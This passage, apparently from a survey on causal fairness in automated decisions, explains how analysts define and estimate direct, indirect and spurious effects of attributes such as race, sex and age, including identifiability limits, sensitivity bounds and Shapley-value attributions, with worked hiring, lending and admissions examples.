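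Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, points out that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a diagram, because an employer's perception today cannot explain why an applicant went to a worse school ten years ago. Weinberger keeps both race and its signals in the model. When researchers randomise the names on job applications, they give an applicant a name that someone of another race would plausibly have. The name matters only because employers take it as a sign of race.

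Weinberger compares this to the authenticity of paintings. Authentic paintings are valuable only because people care about authenticity, so their value is a social fact. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on its price, but can change its label. Authenticity still differs from the label, since buyers can be wrong about whether a painting is authentic. Likewise, race can be a social status and still differ from the names or appearances that signal it. Researchers can also use changes in the signal that they don't control. For example, a 2006 study of traffic stops compared racial disparities by day and by night, on the assumption that police could not see drivers' race in the dark.

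The method works less well when almost everything about a person could be a signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, who seemed to smile too much. A fair test might have to change the smile, the tone of voice and so on, as well as the actor. Weinberger concludes that such cases may have no clear answer, and that the same difficulty can arise in job interviews.

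Classifiers usually receive a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can change the entry for sex and know exactly what has changed. If the software values a mathematics degree more in men than in women, the auditor can detect this by repeating the test with and without the degree. The objection that sex cannot be isolated therefore does not rule out a direct effect of recorded sex on the output. The test does not show what degree a woman would have taken if she had grown up as a boy, so it does not answer the objection for the indirect effect through upbringing.

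### Race as a summary of other attributes

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is partly made up of other attributes and still treat it as a cause. They start with a bird that pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so a single diagram should not treat colour and shade as separate causes. But we can draw one diagram for shades and another for colours, and link them with a rule, called an alignment, that assigns each shade to a colour.

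The colour diagram is a valid summary, or abstraction, if the alignment is causally consistent. This means that changing the shade and then translating the result into the colour diagram gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. For example, the bird stops pecking whether crimson becomes cyan or scarlet becomes turquoise.

Race can be a summary of a person's ancestry, appearance, name, education and social position. One diagram contains these detailed attributes, and another contains race. Race causes a rejection if changing the attributes enough to change the person's race also changes the decision. Modularity has to hold only within each diagram, so the test doesn't require changing race while holding those attributes fixed.

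This answers the logical objection, but it requires the different ways of changing race to have similar effects. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on an application lowers the chance of an interview by 3 percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 8. The effect of race has no single value until someone decides how to combine the two. Mossé and colleagues accept that this decision is partly moral. They also accept that it is largely an empirical question whether race works as a summary at all.

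Even with consistent effects, someone has to choose the right comparison. In a 2020 US Supreme Court case, an employer had fired a man for being gay. He lost his job because of his sex if we compare him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, but not if we compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons use the same facts about the employer. The choice between them depends on whether attraction to women is part of what society expects of a man, and so whether the sex he is attracted to should change along with his own.

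The approach also limits which effects an analyst can divide into parts. If choice of department is part of sex, it belongs in the detailed diagram and cannot also be a mediator between sex and admission in the summary diagram. The analyst can still say that sex affected admission, but not how much of the effect was direct and how much went through choice of department. The analyst can make that division only for features that sex influences but that are not part of sex.

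### Comparing people who are not alike

Investigators use situation testing to check complaints about individual decisions. If a bank rejects a woman's loan application, they find groups of women and men with finances similar to hers and compare the groups' rejection rates. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue against choosing men with similar finances if being a woman has lowered the complainant's income. They attribute the underlying idea, "fairness given the difference", to Kohler-Hausmann.

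The method uses a causal model to estimate the finances the complainant would have had as a man. It then compares women who resemble her with men who resemble this imagined counterpart. In one example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 has a male counterpart with a salary of $50,796 and a bank balance of $13,852.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on 5,000 invented applicants, giving women lower salaries and balances. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. This rule rejected 60.9% of women and 39.2% of men. With groups of 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women (3.2%), while the new method flagged 288 (16.8%). The rule ignores sex, so a woman and a man with identical finances always get the same decision. The 55 cases must therefore come from imperfect matches. Most of the other flagged cases reflect the lower incomes the researchers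 gave women.

The method tests for something different, whether the bank passes on a disadvantage that began elsewhere, so its higher count does not show that it is more accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the bank is responsible for correcting that disadvantage. A better-off counterpart also does not guarantee a different decision. For the male counterpart of the woman in the example, salary plus five times his balance comes to $120,056, so the bank would reject him too.

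The method only partly answers the critics. It allows for Kohler-Hausmann's point that equal credentials can mean different things for different groups. But to calculate the counterpart's salary, it treats sex as a separate cause of salary and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Anyone who thinks that lower pay is part of women's social position will object to that step. The method is therefore useful to people who already accept the causal model but cannot persuade others.

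### Does age escape?

Age seems easier to isolate, because it is the time since a person's birth and does not depend on what anyone thinks of old people. A long credit history takes time to build, but it is not part of being old, since a person can reach 60 without ever borrowing. The arrow from age to credit history therefore represents an ordinary cause, and it makes sense to ask how an older applicant with a short history would fare.

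Law or convention ties other features to age. "Minor" is a legal status that age largely defines, so a diagram with an arrow from age to being a minor has the same problem as the diagram about Catholics. Mossé and colleagues discuss a girl, Oona, whose parents will not let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". If we changed only her date of birth, her parents would still supervise her, so we would not learn how they would treat an adult. We could instead imagine her as an adult in every respect, or a society with different rules for children. These raise different causal questions, and the second concerns the category of child itself rather than Oona's place in it.

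For a lender's software, then, the objection about constitution mostly does not apply to age. The older problem of manipulation is harder to avoid. For an applicant to be 20 years older today, she would have to have been born 20 years earlier. She would have had longer to build a credit history, but she would also have gone to school and looked for her first job in a different economy. The lender can change the age on her application and see how the software responds. But if all its records come from one year, the lender cannot use them to separate the effect of having lived longer from that of having been born earlier.

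## When the effects can be computed from data

Most of the examples so far had known equations, which are enough to calculate the direct, indirect and spurious effects. An auditor usually has only records of people's features and the decisions they received. Whether those records are enough to calculate an effect depends on which effect the auditor wants and which hidden causes the diagram rules out.

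### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine a single value for it. Plečko and Bareinboim define this by comparing causal models. A quantity is identifiable if, whenever two models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of recorded data, they also give the quantity the same value. Finding two such models that give different values is enough to prove that the quantity is not identifiable.

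Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. In the teacher-firing example from Makhlouf and colleagues, records without the school's location would show only that the system fired 5.8% of each group of teachers. Causal models with very different effects could produce those figures, even in a sample of millions.

Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that data alone almost never determine counterfactual quantities. Any estimate of a direct or indirect effect therefore depends partly on assumptions.

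### Computing the mixed term

Nobody can observe the mixed term in the natural direct effect, E[Ŷ(1, W(0))], where the employer treats everyone as a woman but they keep the qualifications they would have had as men. We can split it by the confounders Z and by the value the mediator would take:

E[Ŷ(1, W(0))] = Σ_{z,w} E[Ŷ(1, w) | W(0) = w, Z = z] · P(W(0) = w | Z = z) · P(Z = z).

This step is only arithmetic. The standard fairness model then lets us replace the counterfactual factors with ones we can estimate from records:

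E[Ŷ(1, W(0))] = Σ_{z,w} E[Ŷ | A = 1, W = w, Z = z] · P(W = w | A = 0, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

Suppose Z is age and W is whether an applicant has a career gap. Each factor then needs its own justification.

- **P(Z = z)** is the share of applicants of each age. It stays the same when we change sex because the diagram assumes that sex does not influence age.
- **P(W = w | A = 0, Z = z)** uses men's actual career gaps to represent the gaps that everyone would have as men. This requires that no hidden cause links sex to career gaps among people of the same age.
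- **E[Ŷ | A = 1, W = w, Z = z]** uses the decisions that women actually received. This requires that no hidden cause links the decision to sex or to career gaps.

The last replacement also assumes that, among people of the same age, the career gap someone would have as a man is unrelated to how the firm would treat them as a woman with a given gap. Nobody can test this directly, because no person is observed as both a man and a woman. The assumption holds if the unrecorded causes of career gaps are independent of the unrecorded causes of decisions.

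To find the effect among men only at the firm with the 26-point gap, we replace P(Z = z) in the formula with the age distribution of men. The calculation then averages women's rejection rates over men's ages and career gaps.

| Applicants | Women rejected | Share of men | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no gap | 20% | 48% | 9.6 points |
| Younger, gap | 60% | 12% | 7.2 points |
| Older, no gap | 40% | 32% | 12.8 points |
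| Older, gap | 80% | 8% | 6.4 points |
| All | | 100% | 36.0 points |

The firm actually rejects 26% of men, so the direct effect is 10 points. This matches the answer from the equations, but here we needed only the records and the assumptions.

The calculation also needs overlap, or positivity, which means that every combination of age and career gap that occurs among men must also occur among women. If no older women with career gaps had applied, the 80% in the table would be missing. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other applicants.

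With many features, most combinations are rare, so analysts use statistical models instead of a table. One common method weights each person by the inverse of the probability of their attribute given the confounders. If that probability is 1%, one person counts as 100, and a few unusual cases can dominate the result. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend "doubly robust" estimators, which combine a model of the attribute with a model of the outcome and work if either is correct. A version for the mixed term uses three models and still works if one is wrong. These estimators do not protect against hidden causes.

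### Which effects are identifiable

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, the total, direct and indirect effects can be identified from records for the whole population, for each attribute group and for each stratum of the confounders. The spurious effect can be identified for the population and for each attribute group. An auditor could therefore compute the direct effect of sex for all applicants, for women only or for applicants over 40.

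Effects that condition on a mediator or an outcome are generally not identifiable. For example, a rejected woman may ask how likely she would have been to get in as a man. In the toy model of Berkeley, where the university admits 45% of women and 59% of men, the answer for the average rejected woman is about 25%. But those two admission rates are compatible with any answer from 25% to 100%. Even if we add the department records and assume there are no hidden common causes, the range only narrows to 25% to 85%.

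The question depends on which department the same person would choose as a woman and as a man, and nobody can observe both choices. For the same reason, effects on single individuals cannot be identified from data unless the diagram has no path for the effect to follow. For instance, if no arrow runs from sex to the decision, the direct effect is zero for everyone.

### Two universities with identical records

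Suppose that 80% of women apply to arts and 80% of men apply to science. The other 20% of each sex have an unrecorded trait U, say an independent streak, and choose the department that is less usual for their sex. With women coded as 0, men as 1, arts as 0 and science as 1, this means

W = A xor U,

where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

In world 1, interviewers notice the independent streak and admit everyone who has it, so Ŷ = U. In world 2, the university tries to balance its departments by admitting only people who applied to the department less usual for their sex, so Ŷ = A xor W.

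| Applicants | Share of their sex | Admitted in world 1 | Admitted in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, arts | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Women, science | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Men, arts | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Men, science | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The records are identical, and both universities admit 20% of each sex. In world 1 the direct effect of sex is zero, because the decision ignores it. In world 2, if the university treated women as men but the women still applied to the same departments, it would admit the 80% in arts and reject the 20% in science. The women's admission rate would rise from 20% to 80%, so the direct effect is 60 percentage points, and an equally large indirect effect cancels it.

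The adjustment formula uses only the records, so it gives 60 points in both worlds. This is correct in world 2 but wrong in world 1, because there U influences both department and admission, a shared influence that the standard fairness model excludes.

Comparing people within a department has the same problem. In world 1, the university admits every man who applies to arts and no woman who does, although it never considers sex. Department is a collider on the path sex → department ← U → admission. Among arts applicants, all the men have the independent streak and none of the women do, so anyone comparing them would mistake the effect of the streak for an effect of sex.

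Even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish the two worlds, but one that assigned applicants to departments could, because department affects admission only in world 2.

### Strata that reveal a direct effect

*Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) gives a rule for choosing strata. Once we delete the arrow from the attribute to the decision, the strata must block every remaining path between the two and must not include any consequence of the decision. If we compared only enrolled students, for example, we would find no gap in admissions, because the university admitted all of them.

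In one example, sex influences choice of subject but not test scores, and admission depends on subject and score. The university admits 25% of women and 35% of men with low scores, and 55% of women and 65% of men with high scores. But men and women with the same subject and score are equally likely to be admitted. Both 10-point gaps arise because stratifying by score alone leaves open the path from sex to admission through subject.

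Even with a valid set of strata, discrimination can average out within each stratum. In a second example, men and women have nearly equal admission rates within each subject. But women's admission rate is 5 or 6 percentage points lower than men's among applicants with low scores, and 10 points higher among those with high scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to stratify by all the direct causes of the decision apart from the attribute, and to check every stratum. In world 1, this would require a record of U.

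The damage from a hidden common cause depends on which variables it connects. Plečko and Bareinboim work through the possibilities.

| Hidden common cause of | Effects that remain identifiable |
|---|---|
| Attribute and confounders | All those listed earlier |
| Mediators and outcome | Total and spurious |
| Confounders and outcome | None |
| Attribute and mediators | None |
| Confounders and mediators | None |
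| Attribute and outcome | None |

World 1 belongs in the second row, where the records correctly show a total effect of zero but not how it splits. In every row except the last, a more detailed diagram may recover the missing effects. For instance, a hidden cause may influence only some of the variables in a slot, and the others may provide another way to compute the effect. When a hidden cause links the attribute directly to the outcome, separating the variables in the other slots does not help.

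### The recanting witness

Under the standard fairness model, an analyst can ignore how mediators influence one another only when treating all of them as a single group. Judging them separately can make an effect impossible to compute from data, even without hidden common causes.

Suppose career gaps delay promotion, so sex affects rejection along two paths:

sex → career gap → rejection

sex → career gap → junior post → rejection

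The firm may take seniority into account but must not penalise the gap itself, so an auditor wants to measure the second path on its own. To do this, the auditor gives each woman the post she would have held as a man, while the firm still sees her actual career gap. Her career gap must then have one value for working out her post and another for the firm's direct response to it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

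Suppose half of women and a fifth of men have career gaps, and that everyone with a gap has a junior post, while nobody else does. The firm rejects people who have both a gap and a junior post, so it rejects 50% of women. If the women kept their gaps but had the posts they would have held as men, the firm would reject only those who would also have had a gap as men.

| Women who would have a gap as men | Women still rejected | Effect through junior posts |
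|---|---|---|
| All have one as women | 20% | 30 points |
| Half have one as women | 10% | 40 points |
| None have one as women | 0% | 50 points |

All three possibilities fit the same records. Even experiments that assigned sex, career gaps and posts could not distinguish between them, because researchers could never observe both the career gap a person would have as a woman and the one the same person would have as a man.

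More generally, Avin and colleagues prove that the effect along a chosen set of paths is not identifiable if a variable on one of those paths also affects the outcome through a path outside the set. Their proof constructs two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. Changing the attribute changes this variable for everyone in the first model, but for only a third of people in the second. The path-specific calculation gives an outcome rate of 100% in the first model and 83% in the second.

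*Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that if there are no hidden common causes, only recanting witnesses can prevent the effects from being computed from data. If there are hidden common causes, a set of connected variables can also prevent this. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) calls such a set a recanting district.

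Avin and colleagues note an exception for linear models. If the firm instead added 40 percentage points to the chance of rejection for a career gap and 20 for a junior post, the effect through junior posts would be 20 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 6 points, regardless of which women would have had career gaps had they been men. The problem arises when the firm's response to one mediator depends on the other.

The auditor can still compute some parts of the effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers two mediators, where the first influences the second. In the hiring example, its results mean that the auditor can use records to identify the direct effect of sex and any effect of sex on seniority that bypasses career gaps. The auditor can also identify the combined effect of the two paths through career gaps, but not how much each path contributes.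 An auditor who forbids both of those paths, or allows both, does not need to separate their effects.

*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the effect that passes only through the second mediator, with the first mediator held at a single value throughout. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates language and vision-language models as résumé screeners, uses the same approach when it divides the mediators into two groups.

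### What changes when an auditor can run the model

An auditor can rerun software with changed inputs, but can't do this with past human decisions. In *PC-Fairness* (2019), Wu, Zhang and colleagues model the switch from human decisions to software by keeping the causal model of past decisions and replacing its decision equation with the predictor.

If the records contain every input, a hidden cause can affect the output only through those inputs. The auditor can also test input combinations that never occur in the records, so this step no longer needs overlap.

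Anyone with access to the software can compute the direct effect within a group without assuming anything about hidden causes. Men already have the career gaps they would have as men, so rerunning their files with only the entry for sex changed gives the mixed term. If the firm with the 26-point gap used software, this test would show a direct effect of 10 points, regardless of why sex, age and career gaps are associated.

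The indirect and spurious effects must then account for the remaining 16 points. Splitting these into 12 indirect and 4 spurious points still depends on the diagram, because running the software does not show how many men would have had career gaps if they had been women. If a hidden cause links sex and career gaps, some of the 12 points are spurious rather than indirect.

If the two universities used software, an auditor with access to it could also tell them apart. A program with only sex and department as inputs could not respond to an independent streak. If the streak were an input, the auditor could change it and see the decision change. But if the program also used information the auditor could not see, such as a score from a data broker, the auditor would face the same uncertainty as before.

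### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis estimates how far a result could change if there were a hidden cause of a given strength. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to the law-school data in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They start with a predictor like the Level 3 one described earlier, which uses the leftover parts of college grades and test scores. Their model assumes that these parts are unrelated to each other.

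They then suppose that a hidden cause influences both grades and test scores, so the parts of each that the model doesn't explain are correlated. For each possible correlation, they refit the model, work out the grades and scores each student would have had with a different race, and feed these into the original predictor. They measure the predictor's unfairness by the average squared change in its predictions. With three or more features, an algorithm searches for the combination of correlations below a chosen limit that produces the most unfairness.

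An auditor can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that would produce it. Experts then judge whether a hidden cause could plausibly be that strong.

In the law-school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the first jump and numerical problems caused the last rise. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from race and satisfaction with the job, manager and organisation.

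They also report that two ordinary predictors, one using race and one not, were more unfair at every level of confounding. But they measured unfairness as the difference between each predictor's output and the fair predictor's, not as the change in a predictor's output when race changed. The result therefore does not show that the fair predictor would be less sensitive to race than the others if there were a hidden cause.

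*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies direct, indirect and spurious effects. Its example is a model that predicts prison sentences from race, offence and criminal history, when the data lack housing, family background and birthplace. A parameter Γ limits how strongly the hidden causes can be related to race, and Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding.

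Suppose that, among defendants with the same recorded confounders, half are Black and 30% have unstable housing. Under the limit Γ = 2, the share of the Black defendants with unstable housing could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. The method calculates the largest and smallest effects possible under such a limit. An auditor can raise Γ until the range includes zero, then ask whether hidden causes of that strength are believable. Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep the worst possible effects small.

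They consider hidden causes that link race to the outcome, the mediators or the confounders, but not one shared by the mediators and the outcome, which distinguishes world 1 from world 2.

### Bounds without a limit on hidden causes

Wu and colleagues calculate the full range of effects that fit the data and the diagram. They use the fact that a yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as its cause, or the opposite. Hidden causes can only change how many people respond in each way.

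The method treats the shares of people with each combination of responses as unknowns and requires them to match the records. The records and the effect are both linear functions of these shares, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible effects. No method can give a narrower range without more assumptions. But the number of possible responses grows quickly, from 4 with one yes-or-no cause to 256 with three.

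Their simulations show how much the width can vary. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Simulated effect | True value | Earlier methods | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected paths, one subgroup, with a hidden common cause | 15.1 | not tested | −45.5 to 54.5 |
| Selected paths, everyone, no hidden common cause | 17.9 | −26.1 to 26.6 | 17.7 to 18.4 |
| All paths, first subgroup, no hidden common cause | 34.4 | 8.8 to 50.5 | 8.8 to 50.5 |
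| All paths, second subgroup, no hidden common cause | −5.6 | −43.8 to −2.1 | −7.8 to −2.1 |

In the second row, the new method reduces the width from about 53 points to less than 1. With a hidden common cause, the width is 100 points in all four subgroups tested. We would get the same width if we knew a subgroup's actual approval rate but its counterfactual rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

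With the two universities, for example, the direct effect could be anywhere from −20 to 80 points if we allow any hidden cause of department and admission. If the university treated the women as men, it would admit none of them at the lower figure and all of them at the upper figure.

Wu and colleagues also divided people in the Adult income data into eight groups by age, education and marital status. They counted an effect as discrimination if it exceeded 10 points in either direction. Using their bounds, they found discrimination in four groups and ruled it out in one, but could not reach a conclusion for the other three. The earlier method left four groups undecided, only one more than theirs.

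Average effects also do not show how many people a decision rule harms. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for medical treatments that work partly through a mediator, such as a side effect. It defines direct harm as the share of patients who would do worse with the treatment even if the side effect stayed at its untreated level, and indirect harm as the share who do worse because the treatment changes the side effect.

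In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half the patients and helps the other half, and the indirect effect exactly reverses this for each patient. Nobody ends up worse off overall, but direct and indirect harm are both 50%. Even a randomised trial cannot measure these shares in general, because each patient's outcome is observed under only one condition. Yan and colleagues therefore calculate the narrowest bounds that the distribution of each outcome allows, then tighten them using patients' other characteristics.

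The same problem arises at the firm with the 26-point gap. Treating men as women would raise their rejection rate from 26% to 36%. Perhaps 10% of men would lose their places and nobody would gain one. Or the 26% now rejected might all gain places, while 36% of men lost theirs. We could not determine which from past decisions by human recruiters. If the firm used software that always gave the same answer for the same file, an auditor could run each man's file twice, once as male and once as female, and count how many decisions changed.

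## Telling a response to the attribute from a response to features that go with it

An auditor who can rerun a lender's software can change the age on each application and see whether the decision changes. A developer can make any model pass this test by withholding age from it. But the model may then learn to use features that go with age, including features that had no effect on the decisions it was trained to copy.

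### What a model learns when age is missing

Suppose loan officers refused 40% of young applicants and 10% of old ones whatever their credit history, as in Model 1. A developer then trains software to predict these refusals from credit history alone. The software's best prediction for each applicant is the average refusal rate among applicants with the same type of history, which is 34% for a short history and 16% for a long one.

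The 18-point difference in the officers' decisions was a confounded feature association, and a longer history would not have helped anyone. In the software it is a real effect, because a longer history now cuts an applicant's chance of refusal from 34% to 16%. The software refuses 30.4% of young applicants (0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 16%) and 19.6% of old ones, an age gap of about 11 points, compared with 30 under the officers.

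Withholding age also changes who is refused. The chance of refusal rises from 10% to 34% for old applicants with short histories, who are a tenth of the total, and falls from 40% to 16% for young applicants with long histories.

Extra features bring back more of the gap. If the past decisions depended only on age, the best prediction from other features X is

Ŷ = 10% + 30 points × P(young | X).

The age gap in the predictions is 30 points times the difference between the average value of P(young | X) among the young and among the old. With credit history alone, those averages are 0.68 and 0.32, so the gap is 30 × 0.36 = 10.8 points. Suppose the lender adds a second feature with an equally strong link to age, such as a short time at the current address, and the two features are unrelated among people of the same age. The gap then rises to about 16 points. A third such feature raises it to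 about 20. With enough of them, the software could infer everyone's age, and the gap would return to the full 30 points.

Withholding an attribute can make little difference in real data too. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, trained four types of classifier to predict high incomes from census records, with and without sex as an input. Removing sex changed the gap between men and women from 28.6 to 29.5 points for logistic regression, from 31.5 to 30.2 for a random forest, and from 30.2 to 37.7 for a decision tree. In a second data set, the classifiers predicted which young people had an arrest record. Removing sex cut the gap from 22.3 to 12.9 points for the random forest, but raised it from 3.3 to 9.6 for a support vector machine.

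### Two lenders with the same software

Suppose a second lender trains its software on repayment records instead of past refusals. At every age, 34% of its borrowers with short histories default, compared with 16% of the others.

| Applicants | Refusals in the first lender's records | Defaults in the second lender's records | Score from either lender's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, short history | 40% | 34% | 34% |
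| Young, long history | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Old, short history | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| Old, long history | 10% | 16% | 16% |

Both programs apply the same rule, so rerunning the software cannot distinguish them. Neither reads age, so age has no direct effect in either, and the 11-point age gap in each comes entirely through credit history. But the first program uses credit history as a stand-in for age and passes on the officers' penalty for youth, while the second responds to a difference in risk. A zero direct effect shows that the software does not read the recorded age, but it doesn't explain why the software uses credit history.

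The lenders do differ in their training records. Among people of the same age, defaults vary with credit history in the second lender's records, but refusals do not in the first lender's. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to quantify such comparisons, though its method is meant for medical treatments. The method takes the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people and subtracts the difference that remains after adjusting for every recorded background variable. The result is the bias, which the method splits among those variables.

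We can treat a short credit history as the treatment. In the first lender's records, adjusting for age reduces the difference from 18 points to zero, so age accounts for all of it. In the second lender's records, the difference stays at 18 points after adjustment, so age accounts for none of it. This method only adjusts for recorded variables, so it would miss an unrecorded cause of both short histories and defaults.

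The first lender could have avoided the problem by including age in the training data. The software would then have learned that credit history does not improve its predictions once age is known. The lender could have given everyone the same 25% score by averaging the software's predictions over the ages of all applicants.

### Randomising one input at a time

Datta and colleagues measure an input's importance by replacing it with a random draw from its own distribution and leaving the other inputs alone. The quantitative input influence of input i on a quantity Q is

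ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X is the original data and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with input i randomised. In their example, a moving company's software receives each applicant's sex and lifting ability, which are correlated, and approves 20% of women. Randomising sex leaves the women's approval rate unchanged, while randomising lifting ability raises it. The software therefore responds to lifting ability and not to sex.

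Q can also be the gap between two groups. In Model 1, randomising age removes the whole 30-point gap, and randomising credit history removes none of it. In Model 2, the results are reversed. In the software trained without age, randomising credit history removes the whole 11-point gap, which shows that the gap arises through that input.

In the census data, marital status contributed more than sex did to the gap between the sexes. Randomising marital status narrowed the gap by 9 points, and randomising sex narrowed it by 7. But a feature that goes with the attribute can also make predictions more equal. In the arrest data, randomising drug history, which was correlated with race, widened the racial gap by 8 points.

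Datta and colleagues call features that produce a gap in this way proxies, and leave others to decide whether using them is discriminatory. Their measure gives the same result for both lenders, so it cannot help with that decision here.

Randomising one input at a time can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise sets of inputs as well and average each input's contribution across the sets. They used this method to explain individual predictions. One classifier predicted an arrest record for a man with no history of drug use or smoking, and the most influential inputs were his race, year of birth and sex.

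### Dividing the credit between features

The averages that explained this man's prediction are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Each feature's value is its share of the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. To compute these values, we reveal the person's features one at a time, note how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and average these changes over every possible order. Researchers disagree mainly about what to assume for the features that are still hidden.

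Model 1 gives a young applicant with a short credit history a 40% chance of refusal, 15 points above the average of 25%. A **conditional** Shapley value averages over people who share the revealed feature. If her credit history is revealed first, the expected refusal rate rises to 34%, because most people with short histories are young. Revealing her age then raises it to 40%. If her age is revealed first, it accounts for all 15 points and credit history for none. Averaging the two orders gives 4.5 points to credit history, although Model 1 ignores it.

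An **interventional** Shapley value averages the hidden features over everybody, whatever we have revealed. Revealing the short history therefore leaves the expected rate at 25%, because the age mix stays the same. Whichever feature we reveal first, all 15 points are attributed to age and none to credit history.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They imagine two yes-or-no features that always match and a model that uses only the first. Conditional values still give the second feature half the credit. The paper distinguishes a person's real features from the inputs to a program. Typing "short history" into the software doesn't make an applicant younger, so it should not change what we assume about her age. SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, used interventional values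 to approximate the conditional values its theory called for. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the theory was wrong and that interventional values were the right ones to use.

The conditional value is the right one for forecasting from limited information. Someone who knew only that an applicant had a short history should forecast a 34% chance of refusal under Model 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes conditional values as the natural measure of a feature's predictive importance and interventional values as the natural choice for finding out how a model works. It describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in this kind of analysis. An auditor who wants to know whether software uses an attribute needs the interventional value.

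But interventional values can only represent direct effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that this leaves out root causes. They give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature. Interventional values explain the prediction in the same way for a 13-degree day in winter and in autumn, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their own version uses the causal diagram. When we reveal a feature, we set it with the do() operation and let its effects follow:

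v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where f is the model and S is the set of revealed features. Setting an applicant's age to "young" makes a short history more likely, but setting her history to "short" leaves her age alone.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead use causal knowledge to restrict the order in which they reveal features. The version that favours root causes always reveals causes before their effects, so age comes before credit history. The table compares all four methods for the same applicant. Model 2 gives her a 60% chance of refusal, 25 percentage points above its average.

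| Method | Model 1: age | Model 1: history | Model 2: age | Model 2: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Interventional | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Causal | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Asymmetric | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |

Only the conditional method gives credit history a nonzero value in Model 1, where credit history has no effect. In Model 2, the last two methods give age a nonzero value because age influences credit history. Heskes and colleagues also divide each causal value into a direct and an indirect part, and age's 7.5 points in Model 2 are entirely indirect. This split prevents an auditor from mistaking those points for evidence that the model uses age itself.

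Heskes and colleagues show that the asymmetric method's results can change when an analyst adds a causal arrow where no effect exists. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time, and a model outputs 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature comes before the second, the credits become 0 and ½, although the model and the data are the same.

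Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. The asymmetric value is larger because sex predicts the later features, not because the model relies more on the entry for sex.

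None of these methods shows whether a feature is a stand-in for the attribute. The two lenders use the same software, which scores the young applicant with a short credit history 9 points above average. Interventional values assign all 9 points to credit history, while asymmetric values assign 5.4 to age and 3.6 to credit history. Each method gives the same result for both lenders, even though one copied its officers' prejudice and the other predicted defaults.

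### When the attribute stands in for a missing feature

A model can also use the attribute as a substitute for a feature it lacks. Frye and colleagues created two artificial datasets of university admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men at the university also recommended other men more often than they recommended women, and the admission rates were 64% for men and 36% for women. The records contained sex, department and test score, but not the recommendations.

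The researchers trained a neural network on each data set and measured how much sex added to its accuracy once department was known. Sex added accuracy only on the second data set, so the test detected the unfair process.

In the second case, the network uses sex to predict recommendations that are not among its inputs. An auditor who changed the entry for sex could find a real direct effect in the software. That would not show that the university's staff had looked at applicants' sex, since in the original process the effect went through recommendations.

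### Combinations that cannot occur

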